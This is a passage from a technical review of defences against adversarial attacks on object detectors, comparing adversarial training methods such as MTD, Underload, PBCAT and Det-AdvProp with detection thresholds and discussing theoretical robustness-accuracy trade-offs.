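A detector was not always most robust to attacks on the loss it was trained against. The detector trained on localisation attacks did slightly better against classification attacks than the detector trained on classification attacks, but much worse against DAG, which also attacks classification. MTD came first or a close second against every attack, but its clean accuracy was a third lower than the standard detector's, at 48.0 compared with 72.1. On COCO, clean mAP fell from 39.8 to 27.8, while mAP under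 RAP rose from 2.8 to 16.5.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, objected that an image made to attack one loss may leave the other almost untouched, and that a single object, or a class with many objects, can dominate the total. If an image has nine boxes on cars and one on a pedestrian, the pedestrian contributes a tenth of the average loss, and the attack may concentrate on the cars. Their method caps each object's losses and averages them within each class before adding the classes together, so the pedestrian counts for half. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) supports the concern about mixed losses. In its experiments, attacks on the total loss were no more useful for training than attacks on classification alone.

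A later re-test suggests that the choice between these training methods matters less than it seemed. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked several defended detectors with 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. Earlier evaluations had used steps as large as the whole budget, which tend to overshoot. Under the stronger attack on classification, SSD scored 19.6 with MTD, 21.0 with class-aware training and 20.7 with plain adversarial training on the summed loss. Clean accuracy was about 55 for all three. A fourth defence scored 0.7, although its developers had reported 41.5 under attack.

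The gradients may well conflict, but that did not decide the outcome in these tests. Zhang and Wang got a clean mAP of only 38.7 from plain training on the summed loss, compared with 54.8 here. They trained from scratch, while Li, Chen and Hu started from a detector already trained on clean images. Some of the apparent harm from mixing the losses may therefore have come from the rest of the training set-up.

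The backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, made a large difference. Developers normally train it first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then train the whole detector on a much smaller set of images labelled with boxes. Li, Chen and Hu used a backbone that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table compares it with an ordinary backbone in Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. Both versions of the detector then went through plain adversarial training. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

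| Faster R-CNN | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked at 8/255 | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 80.4 | 0.1 | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| Robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 49.3 | 25.5 |

The robust backbone improved both clean and robust accuracy, though clean accuracy stayed well below that of the undefended detector. Other researchers have designed methods to remove this loss. The successful attacks mostly made the detectors miss objects or report background as objects. Raising the detection threshold reduces the second error but increases the first. The detectors remained weak on small objects, where three different detectors with the robust backbone scored only 5 to 7 under the classification attack, on COCO's stricter average over ten IoU levels.

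### Training against latency attacks

Wang and colleagues, who defined the background margin, based their defence, Underload, on the objectness loss, which they chose as the ordinary loss closest to the specialised losses of latency attacks. For a candidate box on background with objectness C, this loss is −ln(1 − C). It rises from 0.05 when C is 0.05 to 2.3 when C is 0.9, so an attack that raises the loss has to make background look like an object, as a latency attack does.

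YOLOv5's outputs under Overload and under an attack on the objectness loss had a cosine similarity of about 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For an attack on the classification loss, the similarity was at most about 0.2. A detector trained against objectness attacks should therefore also resist Overload, even if the training doesn't reproduce Overload's loss. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness output, but its class scores serve the same purpose.

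On real objects, the objectness loss is −ln C, so an attack that raises it hides the object, which a latency attack has no reason to do. Underload largely avoids this by masking each object and applying the attack only outside the masks. Its developers say they added the masks to concentrate training on the background, where phantoms form most easily. The masks also leave the objects mostly intact for the detector to learn from.

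Larger masks reduced the amount of attack in the training images and steadily raised clean accuracy. Robust accuracy on VOC was highest with masks about 0.9 times the size of the objects. Training starts with masks as large as the objects and shrinks them in stages until the number of candidate boxes under attack falls to what the hardware can process in time.

On a Jetson Orin NX computer, Underload brought a detector under attack from 13 frames a second (about 77 milliseconds per frame) back to 43 (23 milliseconds). The benefit depends on the model. With acceleration software on the same computer, Overload slowed YOLOv5s from 19 to 88 milliseconds, and Underload brought it back to 20. The newer YOLOv8s slowed only from 18 to 22 milliseconds, so it would have met a 33-millisecond deadline without any defence.

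The accuracy results matter more for the general argument. Wang and colleagues compared Underload with Zhang and Wang's MTD and with OOD, a defence that attacks the objectness loss without a mask. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for YOLOv5s on VOC and on BDD, a dataset of driving images.

| Test | Undefended | MTD | OOD | Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, clean | 73.3 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 68.9 |
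| VOC, Phantom Sponges | 7.5 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| VOC, Overload | 4.5 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 53.3 |
| VOC, Daedalus | 12.8 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| BDD, clean | 50.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| BDD, Phantom Sponges | 7.6 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| BDD, Overload | 4.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 | 26.5 |
| BDD, Daedalus | 6.4 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 28.8 |

On VOC, Underload lowered clean accuracy by only 4.4 points, compared with 17.4 for OOD. Both attack objectness, so the mask probably accounts for much of the difference. But on the driving images in BDD, which are closer to the intended use, Underload lowered clean accuracy by 16.1 points and was barely better than the older methods. Objects in BDD are small and most of each image is background, so a mask over the objects leaves nearly the whole image open to attack during training, which would explain why the mask helped so little.

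The tests also used existing attacks. In their survey, Gu and colleagues count Underload among the few defences with directly measured gains in speed, but find that nobody has tested any of the defences they reviewed against an adaptive latency attacker. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, phantom cars were easier to create than phantom boats on a racing track but harder on a beach, so an adaptive attacker might choose the class that best suits the scene. A defender who knows the scene could give that class more weight in training.

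### Training against patches and clothing

In the physical world, an attacker is more likely to carry a printed patch or wear patterned clothes than to change every pixel slightly. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a form of adversarial training for such attacks and tested it on one patch, AdvPatch, and two clothing textures that make detectors miss the wearer. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that works from many angles, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage.

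PBCAT changes training images in two ways. It adds a faint perturbation of at most 4/255 to the whole image, and it gives each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch whose pixels can change by up to 64/255. It places the patch at random, usually near the middle of the object's box, because the detector could learn to find the box from a patch that always sat in the same place. It then divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. If the box is square, the full patch covers 16% of it and the remaining squares cover 8%.

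Clothing covers far more of a person than this, so larger patches might seem the obvious choice. But when Li, Zhu and colleagues doubled the patch's width in a version with 16 squares, average precision (AP) under AdvTexture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. The faint perturbation covers the whole person but leaves the person recognisable. Training with patches alone gave 1.6% AP under AdvTexture, and adding the faint perturbation raised this to 24.9%. Choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to about 60%. (The main results give 60.2%, but the comparisons of design choices give 63.3% for what appears to be the same detector.)

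The main tests used Faster R-CNN and measured AP for people at an IoU of 0.5. The team tested AdvPatch on Inria, a set of photographs of people. For the clothing, they rendered a 3D figure in front of photographed backgrounds, using 376 backgrounds to optimise each texture and 130 others to test it.

| Defence | Inria, clean | AdvPatch | Rendered, clean | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
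| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (finds and removes patches) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Image-wide training, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

These were white-box adaptive tests. PBCAT adds nothing to the detector that could block the gradients, so the attacker could optimise each pattern directly against the trained network. None of the ten defences that worked by other means, such as filtering the image, reached more than 6% AP on either texture. Image-wide adversarial training outperformed all of these defences on the clothing but did worse than Jedi against AdvPatch, contrary to the claim by Li, Zhu and colleagues that it outperformed them all.

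PBCAT's training never included clothing, so the results show some ability to withstand new attacks. However, the team compared different numbers and sizes of squares on the same three attacks as in the final results, which may overstate how well their chosen design works. The results also varied between detectors. With PBCAT, the one-stage detector FCOS reached 55.1% under AdvTexture and 26.0% under AdvCaT, while the transformer-based DN-DETR reached 16.8% and 56.8%. The team also ran their Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing the actual clothes, and it detected the people in most frames. The creators of the textures had supplied those videos, so presumably nobody had optimised the clothes against PBCAT.

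On clean images, PBCAT lost 0.8 points on Inria and gained 6.1 on the rendered scenes, but both datasets test only person detection, and Inria is easy enough that the undefended detector scores 96.2%. The image-wide training in the table follows the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu and lost only 0.3 points on Inria, yet the same recipe cut clean accuracy on COCO's 80 classes from 62.2 to 49.3. A small loss on Inria is therefore weak evidence of a small loss elsewhere. Li, Zhu and colleagues themselves list a slight drop in clean accuracy as a limitation.

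Earlier methods of patch training for classifiers try many positions for each patch, which becomes very slow with many objects. For an image with seven objects, ten attack steps and four candidate positions, one such method would need 350 passes through the network for each weight update. PBCAT needs one because it uses free adversarial training. An appendix to *PBCAT* (2025) gives the total time on eight graphics cards as 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 for image-wide adversarial training. The times were 38 and 26 hours for FCOS, and 48 and 32 for DN-DETR.

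These hours leave out the adversarial training of the backbone on ImageNet. The team considers this step essential, but used a published backbone that had already been trained this way. No such backbone was available for the YOLO detectors, which use their own backbone designs, so the team did not test PBCAT on them. Anyone who wants to protect a YOLO detector this way would first have to train a robust backbone.

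### Why supporters prefer training to a threshold

Supporters prefer adversarial training, despite its drawbacks, because it is meant to help the detector tell objects from background under attack. Changing the threshold only changes which of the scores produced under attack count as detections. AP, the area under the smoothed precision-recall curve, can never be less than precision multiplied by recall at any one threshold, so a low AP limits what any threshold can achieve. Under Phantom Sponges, the undefended YOLOv5s had a mAP of 7.5% on VOC. For a class with that AP, no threshold could find half of the objects with a precision above 15%. Under AdvTexture, with an AP of 0.2%, a threshold low enough to find a tenth of the people would give at least 49 false alarms for every person found. Adversarial training raised these figures to 61.3% and 60.2%, which changing the threshold could not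 have done.

The linear estimate of the background margin shows the same difference. In the earlier example, fabricating a detection took a change of 6/255 at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the image also contains a real pedestrian with a score of 0.88 (a logit of 2), and each 1/255 of change can move that logit by 0.5. Hiding the pedestrian then takes 4/255. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases the change needed for fabrication to 7.7/255 but reduces the change needed for hiding to 2.3/255. If training instead halves the sensitivity of both scores and the threshold stays at 0.5, fabrication takes 12/255 and hiding takes 8/255.

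Lowering a network's sensitivity helps only if its clean scores stay far apart. Halving all the logits would also halve the sensitivity, but at a threshold of 0.5 the attacker would need the same perturbation budgets as before. Low sensitivity alone therefore does not show that a detector is robust, and judging a defence requires both its accuracy under attack and its clean accuracy.

The objective also covers only the changes the attacker is allowed to make during training, and *AdROD* (2026) reports that robustness declines when the attacks differ from those used in training. An adversarially trained detector still needs a threshold, and because retraining changes the scores, the operator has to choose that threshold again, using images from the place where the detector will work.

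## The case that both defences narrow what a detector recognises

Sceptics argue that each defence discards evidence that a detector needs to recognise objects unlike most of those in its training data. A higher threshold removes correct detections that have low scores. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore visual cues that an attacker can change, and in a new place some of those cues may be the only ones that still work. The theory behind the argument about adversarial training comes almost entirely from research on image classifiers.

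### Which objects a stricter threshold removes

A car that covers 200 × 150 pixels at a distance of 10 metres covers about 25 × 18 at 80 metres. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein (2026), in *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, assume that the visual information about an object falls with the square of its distance d, and that the detector's training loss becomes more erratic as the information falls:

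variance of the loss = σ₀²d² + σₑ²

The constant σ₀² sets how fast the variance grows with distance, and σₑ² covers noise that doesn't depend on distance, such as labelling errors. Networks tend to learn examples with steady losses first, so they fit distant objects less well when training time is limited.

The scores of real detectors fit this account. Many of YOLOv11's correct boxes around distant objects scored only 0.3 to 0.6. On VisDrone, a set of images taken from drones, more than 80% of the boxes around distant objects were correct even at scores as low as 0.5, so a threshold of 0.9 would discard boxes that are mostly right. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein also derive the threshold with the lowest expected cost. It is the lowest score at which

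P(correct) / P(false) ≥ cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the system should report any box with at least a 20% chance of being correct. When boxes around distant objects get lower scores than boxes around near objects with the same chance of being correct, a 20% chance corresponds to a lower score for distant objects, so no single threshold suits both.

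Unfamiliar objects, like distant ones, can receive low scores. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) reports low objectness scores, and therefore misses, for objects that were rare in the training data. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) describes open-vocabulary detectors on farm images that may score the same object 0.78 with one text prompt and 0.15 with another. A threshold of 0.5 would keep most detections from SAM3 but remove nearly all from OWLv2 and YOLO World. Taylor and colleagues cite a version of Faster R-CNN whose thresholds were tuned on one set of driving images and whose errors on another set were mostly misses.

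An invented example shows why a test on familiar images can understate how much a defence narrows what a detector recognises. Suppose the detector's logits for pedestrians follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on 3 in clear weather, 1 in light fog and −3 in dense fog. The table gives the share of pedestrians the detector finds.

| Threshold | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
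|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 75% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 54% | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.7 lowers recall by 7 points in clear weather and 38 in light fog. In dense fog, recall falls by only 10 points because the detector already missed nearly everyone at 0.25. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for objects that are moderately hard to detect.

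The number of objects in that middle range is uncertain. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) pasted objects from COCO onto new backgrounds and ran five detectors at a threshold of 0.25. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. On the backgrounds where such objects least often appear, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box, whatever its score, fell by 22.5%. Where a candidate existed both before and after the change, its score fell by only 3.3% on average. Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall. The score comparison excludes objects that lost their candidate altogether, so it probably understates the loss of confidence. It still shows that many misses in unfamiliar surroundings have little to do with the threshold. *Recovering hard-to-find object instances by sampling context-based object proposals* (2015) similarly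 notes that lowering the threshold is a common remedy for missed objects but usually adds little recall.

The evidence on covered objects is also mixed. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, He (2026) hid a target object behind a growing wall of other objects in a simulated robot workspace. OWLv2's average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04, as the sceptics would expect. Grounding DINO's stayed near 0.40, even though the share of scenes in which the target was visible fell from 100% to 12%. However, the study used the highest score in each image, and when the target was hidden, Grounding DINO's confident boxes were all around similar objects nearby. A threshold on the best box in an image therefore can't reveal that the detector has lost the target, and the steady score doesn't show that covered objects score well.

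### One reliable feature and many weak ones

For adversarial training, the best-known theoretical objection comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They describe a classification task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of feature:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₍d₊₁₎ = ηy + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1

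With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 2/√d = 0.02, the sign of any one weak feature is right 50.8% of the time. The average of all of them has a mean of 0.02y and a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.04 can shift each weak feature towards the wrong label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.02y to −0.02y, two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the weak features together are right only 2.3% of the time. The same attack moves x₁ from 1 to 0.96 at worst, which leaves its sign unchanged. Robust training therefore drops the weak features and relies on x₁ alone, which is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

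Tsipras and colleagues use slightly stronger weak features, which together are right more than 99% of the time on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. They also prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − δ on this task has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% under attack. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. Real classifiers can show a similar trade-off. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR10 and found that putting more weight on robustness during training raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in both.

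To extend the example from familiar inputs to new conditions, suppose x₁ represents a pedestrian's outline and the weak features represent fine texture. In a city where many people ride scooters or carry umbrellas, the outline might be correct only 70% of the time, while the texture remains as reliable as before. A poor camera might preserve the outline but blur the texture so much that it becomes useless. The table adds a classifier that combines both kinds of feature in the best way for familiar inputs, as ordinary training would aim to do.

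| Condition | Outline only (robust) | Texture only | Both (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Familiar, under attack | 95% | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| New city, outline less reliable | 70% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Poor camera, texture useless | 95% | 50% | 74.2% |

In the new city, the robust classifier loses 25 points and the ordinary one loses 2.5. With the poor camera, the robust classifier loses nothing and the ordinary one loses 25 points. The model predicts that robust training makes a classifier do worse on familiar images, but it can't predict whether the training helps or hurts on unfamiliar ones, because that depends on whether the features an attacker can change are also the ones a change of scene alters.

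Each side can point to plausible cases. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high accuracy often relies on shortcuts specific to the training environment, which fits the camera example. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) argues for keeping both kinds of feature, using a variation of the two-feature model in which the best classifier overall is right 94.4% of the time and the robust one 88.0%.

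For a detector, the background around an object is probably a feature that is both easy to attack and unreliable in new places. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite earlier work that suppressed detections by altering only the background, and their own tests show how much an unfamiliar background can hurt detection. When they added images with swapped backgrounds and moved, resized or rotated objects to YOLO's training set, misses on ordinary images fell by 9% to 21%, depending on the mix. This shows that a detector can rely less on context without losing accuracy, although the training was not adversarial.

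*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) challenges the central assumption of the two-feature model, that the attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in real image datasets are separated, and proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly around each image could then be both accurate and robust. They blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods that either fail to produce such smoothness or generalise too poorly. This is a strong reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the ideal classifier with the data available, which is the subject of the other objections.

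The model also applies only partly to detectors, because it leaves out box positions and background regions. A distant pedestrian only 18 pixels high has little outline, so dropping the weak features could lower the score of such a pedestrian more than that of a nearby one. If so, the two defences would compound each other, since a higher threshold would remove boxes whose scores adversarial training had lowered. This is plausible but only inferred from the model.

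Researchers have measured the loss on clean images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports that detectors lost nearly 30% on clean images after adversarial training, whereas robust classifiers usually lose little. It attributes the difference to detectors' difficulty in separating robust from non-robust features. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause, since using the robust backbones described earlier recovered much of the clean accuracy without changing the detector's design.

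### Robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but far too few to learn a robust one. Each input has d values, and the two classes are clouds of points centred on θ and −θ. Each entry of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation σ of about d^¼.

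A simple learner can use a single example as its estimate of θ. Each entry is then wrong by about σ, but over d entries the errors largely cancel, and the classifier is right at least 99% of the time. An attacker can stop them from cancelling. By shifting each value by ε in the direction that exploits the learner's error there, the attacker gains about εσ per value, or εσd in total, while the true signal adds up to only about d. Averaging n examples reduces the errors to σ/√n, so the attacker's gain falls below the signal once

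n > ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d

For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do better, apart from a logarithmic factor. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values and a 640×640 one has 1,228,800, so this rule would make the requirement 20 times larger for the bigger image. Learning from real images takes fewer examples than this suggests because neighbouring pixels are similar.

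The result depends on the type of data. In a second task, every value is either +1 or −1. A classifier can remove small perturbations by first rounding each value to the nearer of the two, so one example is again enough for robust learning. This may explain why robustness is relatively easy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

The proof uses only one perturbation per class, fixed in advance, so its lower bound also applies to the worst possible shift in conditions, even when no attacker is responding to the classifier. A detector might therefore need much more data to withstand a bad enough change of scene, whether or not anyone trains it adversarially. Ordinary fog, however, is unlikely to be the worst case.

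Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reply that most of the extra data needs no labels. They split the error under attack into wrong answers on clean inputs and answers that change when the attacker alters the input. The second part can be measured without labels by comparing the classifier's answers before and after the alteration. With too little data of any kind, adversarial training can increase the error under attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes bird classifiers trained on 20 or 50 images, where a larger perturbation budget during training increased the error under attacks that used motion blur or changes in lighting. With more images, adversarial training helped.

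This objection probably carries over to detectors, because drawing boxes is slow and labelled datasets are small. Li and colleagues' finding that robust backbones help also fits the argument, since those backbones had learned from far more images. But one street photograph contains several objects and thousands of background regions, so counting images understates the number of training examples, and nobody has derived a version of the √d rule for boxes.

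### Harm even when a perfect robust model exists

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that accuracy and robustness conflict. On CIFAR10, adversarial training lowered clean test accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, yet the network classified every training image correctly, both clean and attacked. The network was therefore flexible enough to fit both kinds of image, but it generalised less well to images outside the training set.

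In their staircase example, nearly all the inputs are whole numbers and the correct output equals the input, so a straight line fits them almost perfectly. An attacker may move an input slightly to either side, but the correct output stays the same, so the ideal function is flat around each whole number and jumps in between. With 40 training examples, ordinary training learns the line and does well, while robust training learns a few flat steps around the numbers in those examples and does badly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, which cover every step, robust training is more accurate than ordinary training. If the correct output is instead the same for every input, the ideal function is a flat line, and robust training helps at every sample size.

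*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyses linear regression without noise, where the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the original data contain no information about either. The learner sets both weights to 0. An extra training example, standing in for an attacked one, then correctly shows that the two weights add up to 1. The learner changes both weights to 0.5, the smallest values that fit. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

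The expected error is the sum of each squared weight error times the variance of its feature. With variances of 1 and 10, it rises from 1² × 1 = 1 to 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75. Adding one correct example made the model worse because the rule for filling in missing information spread the weight to a feature that varies more in the test data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the original and extra examples together cover every direction.

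Their remedy is robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels a large set of unlabelled images and adversarial training then uses these alongside the original labelled images. They prove that this removes the extra error on clean inputs in their linear setting. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR10 test images that each network classified correctly. Where stated, training also used 500,000 unlabelled images.

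| Training | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy, but stayed 4.6 points behind ordinary training with the same extra images. Robust training against rotations and shifts of the image did not lower clean accuracy (95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training), and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

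Studies disagree about how the amount of training data changes the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR10 shrank as data increased, and that adversarial training never lowered clean accuracy on MNIST. They attribute the disagreement on MNIST to their better starting weights. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that more data can raise clean accuracy, lower it, or do one and then the other, depending on the attacker's strength.

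The staircase argument is not specific to classifiers, but it assumes a learner that prefers the simplest fit, and nobody knows how closely a detector's training matches that assumption. The remedy is also harder to apply to detectors, because the ordinary detector would need a threshold to label new street scenes, and any pedestrian scoring below it would enter the training set as background. Unless training excluded such uncertain regions, it could teach the robust detector to ignore the objects that sceptics worry about.

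### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that classifiers can lose robustness as adversarial training continues, an effect they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR10, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept improving. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Larger networks were more robust but showed the same decline.

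Stopping training early was a simple remedy. With 1,000 images held out to choose the stopping point, a smaller network kept 53.1% robust accuracy, almost equal to its peak of 53.3%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched newer and more complicated methods. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Later work traces the decline to particular conditions. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) finds no decline when the training attack is weak. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the decline to low-quality examples and finds almost none after training on only the better half of the data. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to fitting hard examples, and proves for some models that the harm from them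 grows with the perturbation budget. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that there are networks that fit their attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked images, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations suitably limited, although some gap between training and test performance is inevitable.

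Robust overfitting is a weaker objection to adversarial training for detectors than the others. It is a decline in accuracy on attacked images of a familiar kind, so it provides no direct evidence about fog or new cities. A developer can watch for it by measuring mAP on attacked held-out images during training. However, methods that counter it by avoiding hard examples carry their own risk. In a street scene, the hard examples are likely to include small, distant and half-hidden pedestrians, and a detector that skips them in training may become more robust on average while getting even worse at detecting them.

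## The case that adversarial training need not cost accuracy

Supporters of adversarial training reply that the loss of clean accuracy comes from how developers have carried it out. Lébé and colleagues repeated Zhang and Wang's adversarial training method, MTD, on the VOC dataset. With the original procedure, the SSD detector's clean mAP was 46.6, compared with 78.7 after ordinary training. With a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and no batch-normalisation layers, it rose to 64.1, and the detector also did better under all six attacks tested. More than half of the loss therefore came from the training set-up, but 14.6 points remained.

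Researchers have tried to remove the remaining accuracy loss by handling clean and attacked images separately, training the detector to imitate an undefended one, starting from a more robust network, or building limits on sensitivity into the network.

### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature so that its average over a batch of training images is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. It also stores running averages of the original mean and standard deviation for use after training. Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so when a batch contains both, the layer normalises them using statistics that match neither.

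Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. An equal mixture of the two has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. A clean image with a value of 3 is one standard deviation above the clean mean, but normalising with the mixed statistics turns this value into 0, so the later layers receive it as an average value.

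*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* introduced Det-AdvProp in 2021, which keeps two sets of statistics, main and auxiliary. For each image, the training program creates one version that attacks classification and one that attacks localisation, then chooses between them as MTD does. The network processes the clean image with the main statistics and the chosen attacked image with the auxiliary ones, and the program updates the weights using the sum of the two losses. The developers discard the auxiliary statistics after training, so the detector runs at its normal speed.

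They tested Det-AdvProp on EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, in sizes from the small D0 to the large D5. The table gives mAP, averaged over ten IoU levels, after ordinary training and after Det-AdvProp. COCO-C contains COCO images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They ran the COCO-trained detectors on VOC without further training.

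| Detector | COCO | COCO-C | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 → 34.7 | 21.4 → 22.2 | 55.6 → 55.9 |
| D1 | 40.2 → 40.5 | 24.4 → 25.6 | 60.8 → 61.2 |
| D2 | 43.5 → 43.8 | 26.7 → 27.6 | 63.3 → 63.5 |
| D3 | 46.8 → 47.6 | 28.8 → 30.8 | 65.7 → 66.2 |
| D4 | 49.3 → 49.8 | 30.1 → 32.8 | 67.0 → 67.5 |
| D5 | 51.3 → 51.8 | 31.4 → 33.7 | 67.4 → 68.2 |

The paper's main reported gains are larger, at up to 1.1 points on COCO, 3.8 on COCO-C and 1.3 on VOC, but they come from detectors that were also trained with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image transformations.

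Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Running ordinary training for three times as long raised D3's clean mAP only from 46.8 to 47.0 and changed nothing on COCO-C or VOC, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gains.

Det-AdvProp trained on very weak attacks, with a budget of about 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255. At this budget, even MTD lowered D3's mAP on clean images by only 1.5 points, from 46.8 to 45.3, and raised its mAP on COCO-C from 28.8 to 29.9. Much of the apparent improvement over older adversarial training therefore comes from the smaller budget. Det-AdvProp raised clean mAP by 0.8 points, so its own contribution is the 2.3-point difference from MTD.

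The clean gains are small enough to depend on other choices too. The developers chose the type of attack for each detector size by clean accuracy, apparently using the same validation images on which they report results. They trained D0, D1 and D2 with attacks designed to produce random wrong labels. When they instead used the attack that worked best for the larger detectors, which raises the loss, these three lost 0.1 to 0.3 points on clean images. Results for small objects were also mixed: four of the six detectors gained, while D1 and D4 lost 0.6 points.

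The evidence for gains on COCO-C is stronger, since training with either type of attack improved all six detectors. The gains were largest for random noise (more than 4 points for Gaussian noise), perhaps because it resembles the small pixel changes in the training attacks. The team also trained D3 to detect a single class. Clean mAP rose by 3.3 points for doughnuts, with 1,585 training images, but by only 0.3 for people, with 66,808. This contradicts the expectation that adversarial training does most harm when data are scarce, although the perturbation budget was again about 1/255.

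### Learning from an undefended copy

The Det-AdvProp team measured robustness to corruption and to a change of dataset, but not to attacks. Xu, Chu and colleagues tested Det-AdvProp under attack and compared it with their own method, UDFA, in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2021). UDFA uses knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a teacher network. The teacher here is the detector before adversarial training, with its weights frozen, and the student starts as an exact copy.

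Besides the usual losses on clean and attacked images, UDFA penalises three differences between internal features:

- the student on the attacked image and the teacher on the clean one
- the student on the attacked image and the student on the clean one
- the student on the clean image and the teacher on the clean one

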